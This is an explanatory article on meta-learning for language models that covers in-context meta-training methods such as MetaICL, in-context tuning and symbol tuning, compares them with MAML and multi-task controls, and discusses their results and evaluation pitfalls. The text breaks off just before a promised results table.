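# Meta-learning for language models through in-context training and through gradient updates

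## What it means for a language model to learn to learn

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, means training a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from a handful of examples. Ordinary machine learning improves a model at one task as it trains on more data for that task, whereas meta-learning is meant to improve the model's ability to learn as it trains on more tasks. The idea dates to the 1980s and reached large language models around 2020. Work on these models has since split into two families. In one, the model adapts by processing examples in its prompt, and in the other, it adapts through a few small changes to its weights.

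A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each possible next token. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts by gradient descent. For each piece of training text, the procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Many tasks can be framed as next-token prediction. For example, to classify a film review as favourable or unfavourable, a user can add the word "Sentiment:" after it and check whether the model gives a higher probability to "positive" or "negative".

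### Tasks, support examples and queries

Suppose a model is given eight short film reviews with their labels, four positive and four negative, and must label a ninth. A task is a set of input-output pairs that share one rule, here "label the sentiment of the review". The model learns the task from the eight labelled reviews, which are called the support examples. The ninth review is the query example, and the experimenter scores the model's answer against a label the model hasn't seen. Scoring the model on the support examples would show little, since it could get them right by memorising them.

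Meta-training repeats this exercise over many tasks. Each round draws a task, splits some of its examples into support and query, lets the model adapt to the support examples, measures the loss on the query, and then changes the weights so that the same kind of adaptation would have given a lower query loss. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes the method as one that "treats entire tasks as training examples". The query loss, which would be a test score in ordinary learning, becomes the training signal. Meta-test repeats the exercise on tasks left out of meta-training, without the updates across tasks.

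Meta-learning therefore has two nested processes. The inner loop is whatever adapts the model to one task, and the outer loop is the series of updates across tasks that improve how it adapts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines the inner loop as running over the examples of one task and the outer loop as running over the set of tasks.

### Adapting in the prompt and adapting in the weights

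In-context learning carries out the whole inner loop within the prompt, without changing any weights. The user writes out the eight reviews with their labels, adds the ninth without one, and the model predicts the next token. Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, illustrate how much the examples matter. After "happy" paired with "positive" and "sad" paired with "negative", a model can complete "blue" with "negative", but after "green" paired with "cool" and "yellow" paired with "warm", it can complete "blue" with "cool". A prompt is usually called zero-shot if it contains only an instruction, one-shot if it contains one example, and few-shot if it contains more.

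Fine-tuning adapts the model by changing its weights. The user runs gradient descent on the eight labelled reviews, then gives the updated model the ninth review on its own. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, notes that fine-tuning typically uses thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. With only eight reviews, a few gradient steps may achieve little or may fit the reviews' quirks. Gradient-based meta-learning tries to fix that by training the starting weights so that a few steps are enough.

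Fine-tuning also produces a complete new set of weights for every task. LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by freezing each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and training only a correction to it, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than either dimension. A square matrix of GPT-3's width, 12,288, holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-4 correction to it has 98,304. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a model needs for a new task is simple enough for a low-rank matrix to express. With rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix, they reduced the storage needed per task for GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. This saving matters a good deal for gradient-based meta-learning, which needs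 adapted weights for every task it trains on.

The two places of adaptation look very different, yet one objective covers both. Write $\theta$ for the weights, $S$ for the support examples of a task $T$, and $(x, y)$ for the query input and its correct output. Following the formulation of Wu and colleagues, a learner is anything that turns a support set and a query input into a prediction. Meta-training then looks for the weights that minimise the average query loss after adaptation:

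$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{T}\;\mathbb{E}_{(S,x,y)\sim T}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, S; \theta)\big]$$

The families differ in how they fill in $p$. For in-context learning with the eight reviews,

$$p(y \mid x, S;\theta) = P_{\theta}(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_8, y_8, x),$$

which is the model's ordinary next-token probability given a longer prompt. For gradient-based learning with one step,

$$p(y \mid x, S;\theta) = P_{\theta'}(y \mid x), \qquad \theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{8} \log P_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

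where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\theta'$ are the weights after the model has trained on the eight reviews. (The sign is a plus because the step raises the log-probability of the correct labels.) The outer loop needs the gradient of the query loss with respect to the starting weights $\theta$, the meta-gradient, and that has to pass through the inner step.

Suppose the model gives the correct label of the ninth review a probability of 0.6 before adapting to the eight reviews, for a loss of 0.51, and 0.9 afterward, for a loss of 0.11. Only the 0.11 enters the objective. The objective therefore favors starting weights that do badly on sentiment but adapt well over weights that start decently and don't improve.

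The formulas also show how much each family fixes in advance. A gradient-based learner has a built-in learning rule, and meta-training chooses only where the rule starts from and sometimes the step size. When the eight reviews are given in a prompt, the network has no such rule and must learn how to use them. Wu and colleagues prove that, for classification, a large enough transformer (the standard architecture of language models) can reproduce the predictions of any such gradient-based learner in a single pass. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but whether training finds them, or finds better or worse ones, has to be tested empirically.

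### Why multi-task training is the control

Multi-task training is ordinary training on a mixture of tasks, with no support examples in the prompt and no inner loop. Each training example is a single input and its output, such as a film review and its sentiment or a question and its answer. The objective above reduces to multi-task training when $S$ is empty or, in the gradient-based version, when $\alpha$ is zero.

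A meta-trained model has trained on many examples from many datasets, and much of that practice would help with the ninth review even if the model had not learned to learn. It has seen the answer format, a lot of English opinion and probably other sentiment data. Comparing it with the pretrained model credits all of this to meta-learning. A better baseline is a model trained on the same data without support examples. It gets the same practice, so only the gap between the two models can be credited to meta-learning.

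A comparison isolates the effect of meta-training better when the control also gets the new task's examples at test time. *MetaICL* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) trains a model on prompts that contain worked examples, and its control is trained the same way with no examples in the prompts. That control gets no examples at meta-test either, so a win over it combines the effect of having examples with the effect of having trained to use them. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Snell and Griffiths, 2025) comes closer to isolating the training. Its control is fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA on the shuffled mixture of tasks, then takes the same five gradient steps on the new dataset as the meta-trained models. In the review example, the fair comparison is with a multi-task model that also gets the eight reviews.

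Instruction tuning is closely related. It is multi-task training in which the prompt also describes the task in plain language, such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative". *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) assembled 1,991 language tasks in more than 100 categories for this training and called the result instruction meta-learning. Without worked examples in the prompt, there is no support set for an inner loop to learn from, so the method belongs with the controls despite its name. When the prompt includes worked examples, as in some of the paper's runs, the method becomes in-context meta-training with an added instruction.

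### What "unseen" can mean

Nearly every paper in this field reports results on unseen tasks, but how far those tasks are from the training data varies widely. We can distinguish four grades of distance, based on what meta-training contained. The test can be the same for all four, using the eight film reviews and the ninth.

| What is new at meta-test | What meta-training contained |
|---|---|
| Only the inputs | Other reviews from the same dataset, with sentiment labels |
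| The dataset | Other sentiment datasets, including film reviews from other sites |
| The type of task | Questions and answers about films, but no sentiment labelling |
| The domain as well | No sentiment labelling and no text about films |

Iyer and colleagues measure the first three grades separately: held-out instances of tasks seen in training, new tasks from seen categories, and tasks from categories left out of training. Held-out instances of seen tasks test only ordinary generalisation, so success on them is not evidence of learning to learn. The domain grade comes from Min and colleagues, who report separate scores for target datasets on subjects that no meta-training task covers, such as finance, climate or medicine.

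The order reflects distance, which is only a rough guide to difficulty. A domain can be new while the type of task is familiar, and some datasets are easy. When Min and colleagues trained their multi-task control on question answering and tested it on other question-answering datasets, it scored 45.7% over all of them and 71.2% on the subset in unseen domains. A high score on a distant task may mean that the task was easy, which is another reason to give more weight to the gap between the model and the control than to the model's score.

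A task can look newer than it is for two reasons. The first is that datasets share sources, so a "new" one may repeat text from an old one. Iyer and colleagues searched for 13-word sequences shared between training and test tasks, and examined by hand every pair in which more than 1% of the test set overlapped, about 14,000 pairs. The second problem is harder to fix. "Unseen" nearly always means absent from meta-training, but the underlying language model has already trained on a vast body of web text. When Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark text from GPT-3's training data, a bug let long documents through, and they had to drop several benchmarks that overlapped almost completely. Film reviews with star ratings are common on the web, so the sentiment task was probably never strictly new to a pretrained model.

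Even without leaks, the outer loop can fit its training tasks too closely, so that what the model has learned about learning works on those tasks but fails on others. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) call this meta-overfitting in their survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, and describe it as fairly common, especially when there are few training tasks.

### From 1987 to GPT-3

The subject began with Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*. He argued that a learning system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it, but conceded that the computers of the day fell well short of what this needed. Around 1990, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed learning the learning rule itself, as a function with adjustable parameters. According to the history in *Convolutional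 Conditional Neural Processes* (2024), the now standard use of gradient descent for the outer loop dates from work by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues in 2001, with a precursor by Schmidhuber in 1991.

Other researchers in the 1990s focused more on the benefits of learning to learn than on its mechanism. Thrun studied learners that face a stream of tasks and found that, in object recognition, those that reused knowledge from earlier tasks generalised more accurately from less data. Thrun and Pratt (1998) introduced a book of work on the subject, *Learning to Learn*. Hospedales and colleagues credit Thrun with a definition from this period: a learner learns to learn if its performance on a family of tasks improves with the number of tasks it has seen. Multi-task training can meet this definition, but researchers now usually also require an explicit objective that scores the model after it has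 adapted.

Finn and colleagues introduced the best-known objective of that kind in 2017 with MAML, which trains the starting weights so that one or a few gradient steps on a new task give good results. MAML requires only a model that gradient descent can train, so it carried over readily from image classification to other settings.

GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in its prompt was almost a by-product of its training. Brown and colleagues trained the 175-billion-weight model only to predict the next token, then tested it with no worked examples, one, or many (10 to 100) in its prompt. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On some tasks that compare two pieces of text, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, the model did little better than chance even with examples. Brown and colleagues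 described pre-training as the outer loop of meta-learning and in-context learning as the inner loop. They cited Hochreiter's 2001 work as a forerunner because its network also adapted through its activations while its weights stayed fixed. They argued that plain text can serve as an outer loop because it already contains a broad mixture of tasks, which people doing multi-task training have to collect by hand.

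"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognises one it met in pre-training, and suggests that the answer varies by task. GPT-3 seems to learn to unscramble words from the prompt, but it must have learned translation in pre-training, because a few-shot prompt is too short to teach a language. Sentiment labelling is surely closer to translation, and the eight reviews may do little more than show GPT-3 which familiar task to perform.

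## Training on prompts that contain worked examples

GPT-3 learned to use the examples in its prompt as a side effect of predicting web text. In October 2021, two groups tried to train that skill directly. Min and colleagues introduced MetaICL, and Chen, Zhong and colleagues introduced in-context tuning in *Meta-learning via Language Model In-context Tuning* (2021). Both groups fine-tuned a pretrained model on prompts that each held several solved examples of one task, followed by an unsolved one for the model to answer. Their models all had fewer than a billion weights, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. The scores below therefore show how much this training could improve weak in-context learners, and are a poor guide to how much it would improve a current model.

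### One training step

A MetaICL training step goes as follows:

1. Pick one task at random from the meta-training collection.
2. Draw k + 1 labelled examples of that task, with k normally 16.
3. Join them into one text, leaving off the last output.
4. Compute the loss on that last output alone, and update the weights.

With k = 3 and film-review sentiment as the task, the text looks like this:

```
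A joyless two hours.
negative

Funny from the first scene to the last.
positive

I would happily watch it again tomorrow.
positive

The plot makes no sense.
```

The model should continue with "negative". One line break separates an input from its output, and three separate one example from the next. The prompt has no instruction and no cue such as "Sentiment:". Min and colleagues used the original datasets' label words because writing a template for each of 136 tasks would take a lot of work and small changes in wording make results unstable.

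This is the in-context objective from the previous section, with the last example as the query. The three earlier labels don't enter the loss directly, but they can affect the final prediction, so the gradient adjusts how the network uses them. If using the solved reviews raised the probability of "negative", the update strengthens that behaviour. The objective doesn't favour using the examples over ignoring them, so the update also strengthens any shortcut that lowers the loss, such as judging the last review from its words alone. This probably explains some of MetaICL's odder results.

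Each training step also computes the loss on only a handful of the up to 1,024 tokens it processes. In the main collection of training tasks, the average input has 82 tokens and the average output has fewer than three. GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens means that some prompts hold fewer than the nominal k = 16 examples. Classification prompts just fit, at about 899 tokens for 16 examples by the count in *MEND* (2024). Question-answering inputs average 143 tokens before trimming, so only about seven examples fit. Min and colleagues cut each example to at most 256 tokens and dropped the earliest text when a prompt was still too long.

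At meta-test, the model gets 16 labelled examples of a new task, one query and a list of candidate answers. Its prediction is the candidate it gives the highest probability.

### Predicting the review from the label

The version of MetaICL that worked best turns the problem around. Instead of predicting the label from the review, it predicts the review from the label. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, had introduced the idea a few months earlier for models without meta-training, borrowing it from machine translation. It rests on Bayes' rule:

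$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}.$$

The review $x$ is the same whichever label we consider, so $P(x)$ does not affect the ranking. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, $P(y)$ does not affect it either. The best label is then the one that makes the review most probable. Suppose the log-probability of "The plot makes no sense" is −21 after the label "negative" and −24 after "positive". The channel model predicts "negative", and by Bayes' rule the probability of that label is about 95%.

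Channel MetaICL only requires putting each label before its review. Each training text ends with a label, and the loss covers every token of the review that should follow. In the main collection, each step therefore scores roughly thirty times as many tokens as in the direct form.

Even without meta-training, the channel form was much steadier than the direct form. In the noisy-channel study, Min and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on eleven classification datasets with 16 examples in the prompt, varying the examples and the wording of the labels over 20 runs. The direct form averaged 38.5% accuracy, below its 43.5% with no examples, while the channel form averaged 58.9%. On one film-review dataset, the worst of the 20 direct runs scored 50.6%, about chance, while the worst channel run scored 83.1%. Correcting the direct form for the model's general preference for some label words closed part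 of the gap, but the best direct variant still trailed the best channel variant by 3.1 points on average and by 7.2 points in the worst case.

Two things seem to explain the difference. First, a direct model must output a label, and small language models tend to favor certain labels for irrelevant reasons, such as a label appearing last in the prompt. A channel model doesn't output a label, so this bias has less opportunity to affect it. Second, a channel model must account for every word of the input, so it extracts more information from each example. An experiment in the same study supports the first explanation. When the researchers tuned GPT-2 on film reviews with only one of the two labels, every direct method scored exactly 50% on new reviews, but channel prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed before the text, scored 80.9%.

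The channel form needs one pass through the model for each candidate label, and it doesn't extend easily to open-ended answers, which have no short list of candidates and no obvious prior. Its advantage also shrinks as labelled data grows. *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025) reports the same pattern for a related family of classifiers, which beat conventional ones when labels were scarce but lost most of their lead as data increased. The autoregressive kind, the closest relative of the channel model, was also more sensitive to noise.

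### The test and its seven splits

Min and colleagues meta-trained GPT-2 Large (770 million weights) on tasks from a pool of 142 English datasets. They split the pool into training and target tasks in seven ways, and tested on 52 different target tasks in all. Training each model for 30,000 steps took four and a half hours on eight GPUs.

"Unseen" means different things in different splits. In one split, the model trains on large datasets (10,000 examples or more) and is tested on small ones, whose task types may also appear in training. In two others, it trains on either classification or question answering and is tested on new datasets of the same type. The remaining four each exclude one type of task from training: classification, question answering, paraphrase detection, or natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

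Min and colleagues report no overlap between training and target tasks, but the dataset lists in their appendix contain a few cases. SICK, an entailment dataset, is both a training dataset and a target in the NLI split. The question-answering split trains on one version of the WinoGrande dataset and tests on another. The "non-classification" training tasks include predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, while one target is to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The multi-task control trained on the same lists, so it benefited too, and a single overlap changes an average over twenty targets only a little. SICK could matter more because its split has only eight targets.

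For each target task, the researchers drew five sets of 16 support examples and recorded the average and worst scores. Classification tasks are scored by macro-F1. This gives each label a score from 0 to 100, based on how often the model is right when it gives that label and what share of the label's true cases it finds, and averages the scores over the labels. Other tasks are scored by accuracy. The table shows averages over all target tasks in each split, with the number of tasks in parentheses. For multi-task training, the table shows the better of the direct and channel forms.

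| Trained on → tested on | Raw GPT-2, channel | Multi-task, no examples | Direct MetaICL | Channel MetaICL | Fine-tuned on the 16 examples | Meta-trained, then fine-tuned | Raw GPT-J, channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large datasets (61) → small datasets (26) | 43.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 49.1 | 46.4 | 52.0 | 48.6 |
| Classification (43) → classification (20) | 46.3 | 40.9 | 43.4 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 53.5 | 51.5 |
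| Non-classification (37) → classification (20) | 46.3 | 42.2 | 38.1 | 50.6 | 50.7 | 51.2 | 51.5 |
| QA (37) → QA (22) | 40.8 | 45.7 | 46.0 | 44.9 | 41.8 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| Non-QA (33) → QA (22) | 40.8 | 36.4 | 38.5 | 41.9 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 47.0 |
| Non-NLI (55) → NLI (8) | 39.9 | 40.7 | 49.0 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 57.0 | 47.2 |
| Non-paraphrase (59) → paraphrase (4) | 45.4 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 52.2 | 54.7 | 53.7 | 51.0 |

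### What the main results support

Among the GPT-2 models that keep their weights fixed on the target task, Channel MetaICL came first in six of the seven splits. The exception was the split that trains and tests on question answering, where direct MetaICL scored 46.0 and plain multi-task training scored 45.7. When the training tasks are this similar to the test tasks, multi-task training alone seems to account for nearly all of the performance.

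Channel MetaICL beat the multi-task control by 5 to 17 points in the other six splits, but that control gets no examples at test time. In five splits, the control did worse than raw GPT-2 with 16 examples in channel form. (Google's FLAN team had also found that multi-task training helped on unseen tasks only in very large models.) Raw channel GPT-2 is therefore the better baseline for most of the table. Channel MetaICL beat it by 4 to 7 points in five splits, by 14.7 on NLI, and by only 1.1 on question answering after training on other tasks.

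Min and colleagues also scored separately the targets whose subject matter appears in no training task, and MetaICL's leads look larger there. With training on large datasets, Channel MetaICL scored 47.7 on these targets, against 39.6 for raw GPT-2 and 36.3 for the multi-task control. These scores rest on very few datasets. *MAML-en-LLM* (Sinha, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which reran MetaICL on a 355-million-weight GPT-2 with the same splits, lists four unseen-domain targets in each of the first five splits and one in each of the last two. Direct MetaICL's high score of 80.1 on NLI in an unseen domain comes from a single dataset, SciTail.

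The most demanding comparison is with a model that is meta-trained on the same tasks and then fine-tuned on the 16 examples, which comes close to the fair control described in the previous section. This model had a higher average score than Channel MetaICL in six of the seven splits, usually by one to three points. But Channel MetaICL had the better worst-case score in four splits, including NLI, where it scored 51.9 against 44.6. With only 16 examples, an unlucky draw can spoil fine-tuning, and conditioning on the examples in the prompt is apparently less sensitive to the draw.

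GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, was the largest public model of its kind when Min and colleagues wrote their paper. With about an eighth of the weights, Channel MetaICL beat raw GPT-J on three splits and came within a point of it on two more. GPT-J stayed clearly ahead on question answering, and its direct form did better still, at 50.8. Answering questions draws on stored knowledge, and a few hours of meta-training can add little of that to a small model.

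Model size mattered less than one might expect within the GPT-2 family. Channel MetaICL on the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) scored 46.2 on the small-dataset targets, while the 1.5-billion-weight version scored 43.5 without meta-training. Memory limits kept the group from meta-training that larger version. The middle size scored 44.3, lower than the smallest, so differences of a couple of points in these tables may not mean much.

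### Which training tasks and prompts helped

Min and colleagues varied one training factor at a time in the split that trains on large datasets and tests on small ones. They trained on 7, 15, 30 and 61 tasks, using ten random selections of tasks for each size below 61. Scores rose on average with the number of tasks but varied a lot between selections of the same size, so the choice of tasks mattered as well as the number.

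To test variety directly, Min and colleagues compared two sets of 13 tasks. One mixed question answering, NLI, relation extraction, sentiment and other types, while the other contained only sentiment, topic and hate-speech classification. Direct MetaICL scored 45.6 with the varied set and 38.8 with the narrow one. Channel MetaICL dropped much less, from 47.2 to 45.3. Direct MetaICL also scored higher with the varied set than with all 61 tasks (43.3). They tried only one set of each kind, so luck may have played a part, but the result suggests that adding more tasks to a good mixture can make it less effective.

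To find which individual tasks help, they then trained on 50 random sets of seven tasks and checked which datasets tended to appear in the successful sets. Well-made datasets covering many subjects did well. Datasets designed to trick models did badly, as did one that required writing database queries. Many other results had no obvious explanation. For example, sentiment datasets helped even though only three of the 26 targets were about sentiment.

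Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 0 to 32 generally helped, but the gains levelled off near 16. Min and colleagues suspect this happened because longer prompts no longer fit within the prompt limit.

Instructions also helped. On a subset of 32 training tasks and 12 targets with human-written instructions, Channel MetaICL scored 42.2 without instructions, 45.3 with one per task and 46.9 with about eight per task. Direct MetaICL without instructions (40.4) beat multi-task training with them (37.1). But adding an instruction to the examples raised raw GPT-2, prompted directly, from 34.5 to 45.2, above direct MetaICL with instructions (43.2) and within two points of the best meta-trained model. A good part of MetaICL's benefit for this small model seems to have come from helping it identify the kind of task, which a one-sentence instruction could also do.

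### Where the model did not use the examples

On paraphrase detection, direct MetaICL had a macro-F1 of 33.1 both on average and in the worst case. The worst-case figure uses the lowest of five runs on each dataset, so the two can match only if each dataset's score was practically the same whichever 16 examples were in the prompt. A model that always gives the same answer on a balanced two-label task has a macro-F1 of 33.3. Direct MetaICL therefore almost certainly gave every input in a dataset the same label, whatever the examples showed.

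Channel MetaICL's 52.2 on the same four datasets is close to chance, since all four have two labels and random guessing on a balanced two-label task scores about 50. The best score in that row of the table, the fine-tuned model's 54.7, is only slightly higher. None of these models had learned much about paraphrase. The channel form did avoid collapsing onto one label, which is useful and accounts for most of its 17-point lead over multi-task training on this split.

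Direct MetaICL also barely improved at classification after training on other kinds of task, scoring 38.1 against 37.4 for raw GPT-2 prompted the same way. Random guessing on those 20 target tasks scores 36.0.

Min and colleagues ran a sharper test of whether the model learns a rule from the prompt. They replaced the label words with random English words, such as "apple" for "positive" and "orange" for "negative". A model that learns the rule from the examples should still do well, since the examples show which reviews go with which word. Channel MetaICL fell from 50.7 to 36.5, which is chance level, and direct MetaICL fell from 43.4 to 30.1, so the models had relied on the meanings of the label words.

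They then meta-trained new models with the label words scrambled again at every step, so the models could not use that shortcut. Direct MetaICL scored 43.5 on random labels it had never seen, while multi-task models trained the same way stayed at or below chance. This is the study's best evidence that such training can make a model infer a rule from its examples, and it lowered scores on the original labels by less than three points. They still judged the scores fairly poor.

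A follow-up, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), supports the same conclusion. When the examples in the prompt had randomly chosen labels, MetaICL lost only 0.1 to 0.9 points, less than models without meta-training usually lost.

### In-context tuning and the comparison with MAML

Chen and colleagues worked at the same time as the MetaICL group and trained on nearly the same objective, with an instruction at the start of every prompt. A sentiment prompt might open with "Is the comment positive?", followed by up to five labelled comments and the comment to classify. They used two collections of tasks. In the first, the model completes facts from a knowledge base, such as a person's place of birth. Each of 29 relations counts as a task, and the unseen tasks are relations left out of training. The second has 204 yes/no classification tasks, and the researchers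 excluded from training any task similar to the test tasks.

Early experiments showed that models favoured answers that had already appeared among the examples, so the researchers also trimmed each relation in the factual collection until no answer made up more than 2.5% of the cases.

Unlike the MetaICL group, they compared their method with gradient-based meta-learning, using first-order MAML, which reduces computation by leaving out the second-derivative terms of the meta-gradient. The table shows results with five examples. Fact scores are the percentage of questions for which the model's first choice was right. Yes/no scores are the chance, in percent, that the model ranks a true "yes" case above a true "no" case, so guessing would score 50.

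| Method | Facts, BERT-Base (110M) | Facts, BERT-Large (340M) | Yes/no, GPT-2 Medium (345M) | Yes/no, GPT-2 Large (774M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model with examples | 14.1 | 18.6 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| First-order MAML | 16.9 | 21.4 | 63.3 | 63.9 |
| Instruction tuning, then fine-tuning | 20.0 | 23.9 | 67.0 | 69.4 |
| In-context tuning | 19.6 | 24.3 | 67.4 | 69.8 |

In-context tuning beat MAML in every comparison, by about three points on factual tasks and five on yes/no tasks. Chen and colleagues argue that pretrained language models are already good at continuing patterns, and that in-context tuning uses this ability better than a few gradient steps do.

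The third row makes the MAML result hard to trust. Instruction tuning followed by ordinary fine-tuning involves no meta-learning, yet it beat MAML by 2.5 to 5.5 points. MAML is meant to prepare a model for such fine-tuning, so it should at least match a model trained without that preparation. On GPT-2 Large, MAML with five examples even did worse than instruction tuning with no examples (63.9 against 66.3).

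The way the methods were tuned may explain this result. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate in MAML's inner and outer loops and tried one, two or four inner steps. The fine-tuning baseline got its own learning rate and between 5 and 40 passes over the examples. Sinha and colleagues also object that Chen and colleagues used only the first-order approximation and a single task in each inner step. The comparison shows that in-context tuning was easier to get working, which has some practical importance, but it is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned MAML would do.

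The same critics argue that neither MetaICL nor in-context tuning is really meta-learning, since both are multi-task fine-tuning with examples added to the prompt. That describes the optimisation accurately, but whether the methods are meta-learning depends on whether adapting to examples in the prompt counts as an inner loop. The random-label results suggest that a model can learn to adapt this way, though ordinary MetaICL training mostly didn't teach it to.

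In-context tuning's clearer benefit was stability. Compared with the raw models, it cut the variance from reordering the examples by 68% on the factual tasks and 83% on the yes/no tasks, and the variance from choosing different examples by 56% and 40%, respectively. Chen and colleagues think this is because the model sees many orders and selections of examples during training.

In-context tuning scored within half a point of instruction tuning followed by fine-tuning on the models in the table. On a larger model with 900 million weights, it led by 1.8 points with five examples. Fine-tuning did better in the MetaICL experiments, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the 16 examples used there gave gradient descent more to learn from.

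Prompting and fine-tuning can also work together on a single task. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model on prompts that contain several examples of one known target task, and keep examples in the prompt at test time. On 23 hard reasoning and language tasks with 30 labelled examples each, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model scored 52.8% with fine-tuning alone, 57.1% with prompting alone and 68.7% with both. Their method computes the loss on every answer in the prompt, while MetaICL computes it only on the last. It also needs a separate fine-tuning run for each task, which MetaICL was meant to avoid.

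### Larger models and open-ended answers

MetaICL's tests covered only tasks with a list of candidate answers. While developing OPT-IML, Iyer and colleagues tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model and also tested it on tasks where the model has to write its own answer. Models trained with a fixed number of examples per prompt tended to do worse when given a different number, so they put a random number of examples in each training prompt, from zero to five and most often zero.

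MetaICL training helped on multiple-choice knowledge questions and some other tasks scored by comparing candidate answers. But with five examples in the prompt, every version lowered the overall average, from 56.0 without MetaICL training to between 51.6 and 55.0. The losses came from tasks where the model had to write out its answer. On word analogies, the score dropped from 55.9 to 43 or less. The models often failed to follow the output format shown in the examples, and on reasoning tasks, those trained with the original loss gave short answers even when the examples contained worked reasoning. Changing the separator between examples at test time reduced the problem considerably, so the models had probably overfitted to the line breaks in their training prompts.

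Bornschein and colleagues later recovered part of the lost performance by spreading the training loss over the other examples in the prompt. Iyer and colleagues left MetaICL training out of the final OPT-IML models, although it had raised scores on two standard benchmarks by 2 to 3 points.

*Pre-Training to Learn in Context* (2023), which moves the training on in-context examples into a pretraining stage, shows a similar weakness. Its model beat MetaICL on 77 of 105 instruction-following tasks. Relative to this model, MetaICL's three best tasks were all yes/no classification, and two of its three worst required the model to write text.

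## Later forms of in-context meta-training

The MetaICL results showed that a model can sometimes do well in in-context meta-training without learning from how the examples are labelled. Given a prompt of labelled film reviews, for example, it can infer the task from the reviews, the label words and sometimes an instruction. If it can already judge sentiment, it can ignore which label goes with which review. Later researchers changed the training sequence, either to prevent this or to use tasks that a model can't solve with prior knowledge alone.

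### How much the labels matter

The follow-up to MetaICL, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, measured how much models rely on the pairing of inputs with labels. Min and colleagues tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Each prompt held 16 examples, either with correct labels or with labels picked at random from the task's options. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice.

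On a two-label task, about half of random labels are right by chance, so the researchers also tested prompts in which every label was wrong. With these prompts, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification. MetaICL, the only meta-trained model in the study, kept 92% of the gain it got from having examples in the prompt, and on multiple choice it kept all of it.

In further tests, the direct form of MetaICL kept 95% of its classification gain when the researchers replaced the example inputs with random sentences from an outside corpus and labelled them at random. It apparently used the examples only for the set of possible labels and the answer format. The channel form, which predicts the input from the label, kept 82% of its gain when the inputs were real but the labels were random English words. Prompts that listed only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no examples.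 Min and colleagues suspect that meta-training strengthens whichever clue is easiest to use, and that the pairing of inputs with labels is the hardest.

The averages hide some variation. GPT-J, for example, lost nearly 14 points with random labels on a financial sentiment dataset. The datasets were also standard benchmarks, so the finding mostly concerns tasks that a model can already partly do. A model that ignores the labels will fail at a task with a new rule.

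Small open models still seem to use examples partly as hints. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion weights on natural language inference. A few representative examples generally worked as well as a larger number. When the prompt had only one example, its label strongly affected most models' performance, and an example of entailment worked best. One example can't show the boundary between the labels, so the effect probably comes from a bias toward certain answers.

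### Replacing labels with arbitrary symbols

The most direct way to make a model learn from the examples in its prompt is to remove every other clue to the task. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) removed the instruction and replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols. Positive film reviews might be labeled "foo" and negative ones "bar". The query gives no hint of what "foo" means, so the model can lower its loss only by comparing the examples. Each prompt uses newly chosen symbols, so the model can't learn that "foo" always means "positive".

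MetaICL had similarly scrambled label words during training, but on a much smaller model. Wei and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that MAML has the same weakness and can memorise labels when the training tasks allow it.

"Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models" started from Flan-PaLM, a family of Google models already instruction-tuned on about 1,800 tasks, and tuned it on 22 classification datasets with the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols. Each prompt had 2 to 10 examples per class. The symbols were numbers, short strings of letters and unrelated words. Tuning used about 30,000 of them, and another 270,000 were kept for testing. It took only 4,000 steps for the smaller models and 1,000 for the one with 540 billion parameters.

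The main test used 11 datasets that neither round of tuning had included, with four examples per class. The table shows average accuracy before and after symbol tuning. Random guessing scores 42.4%.

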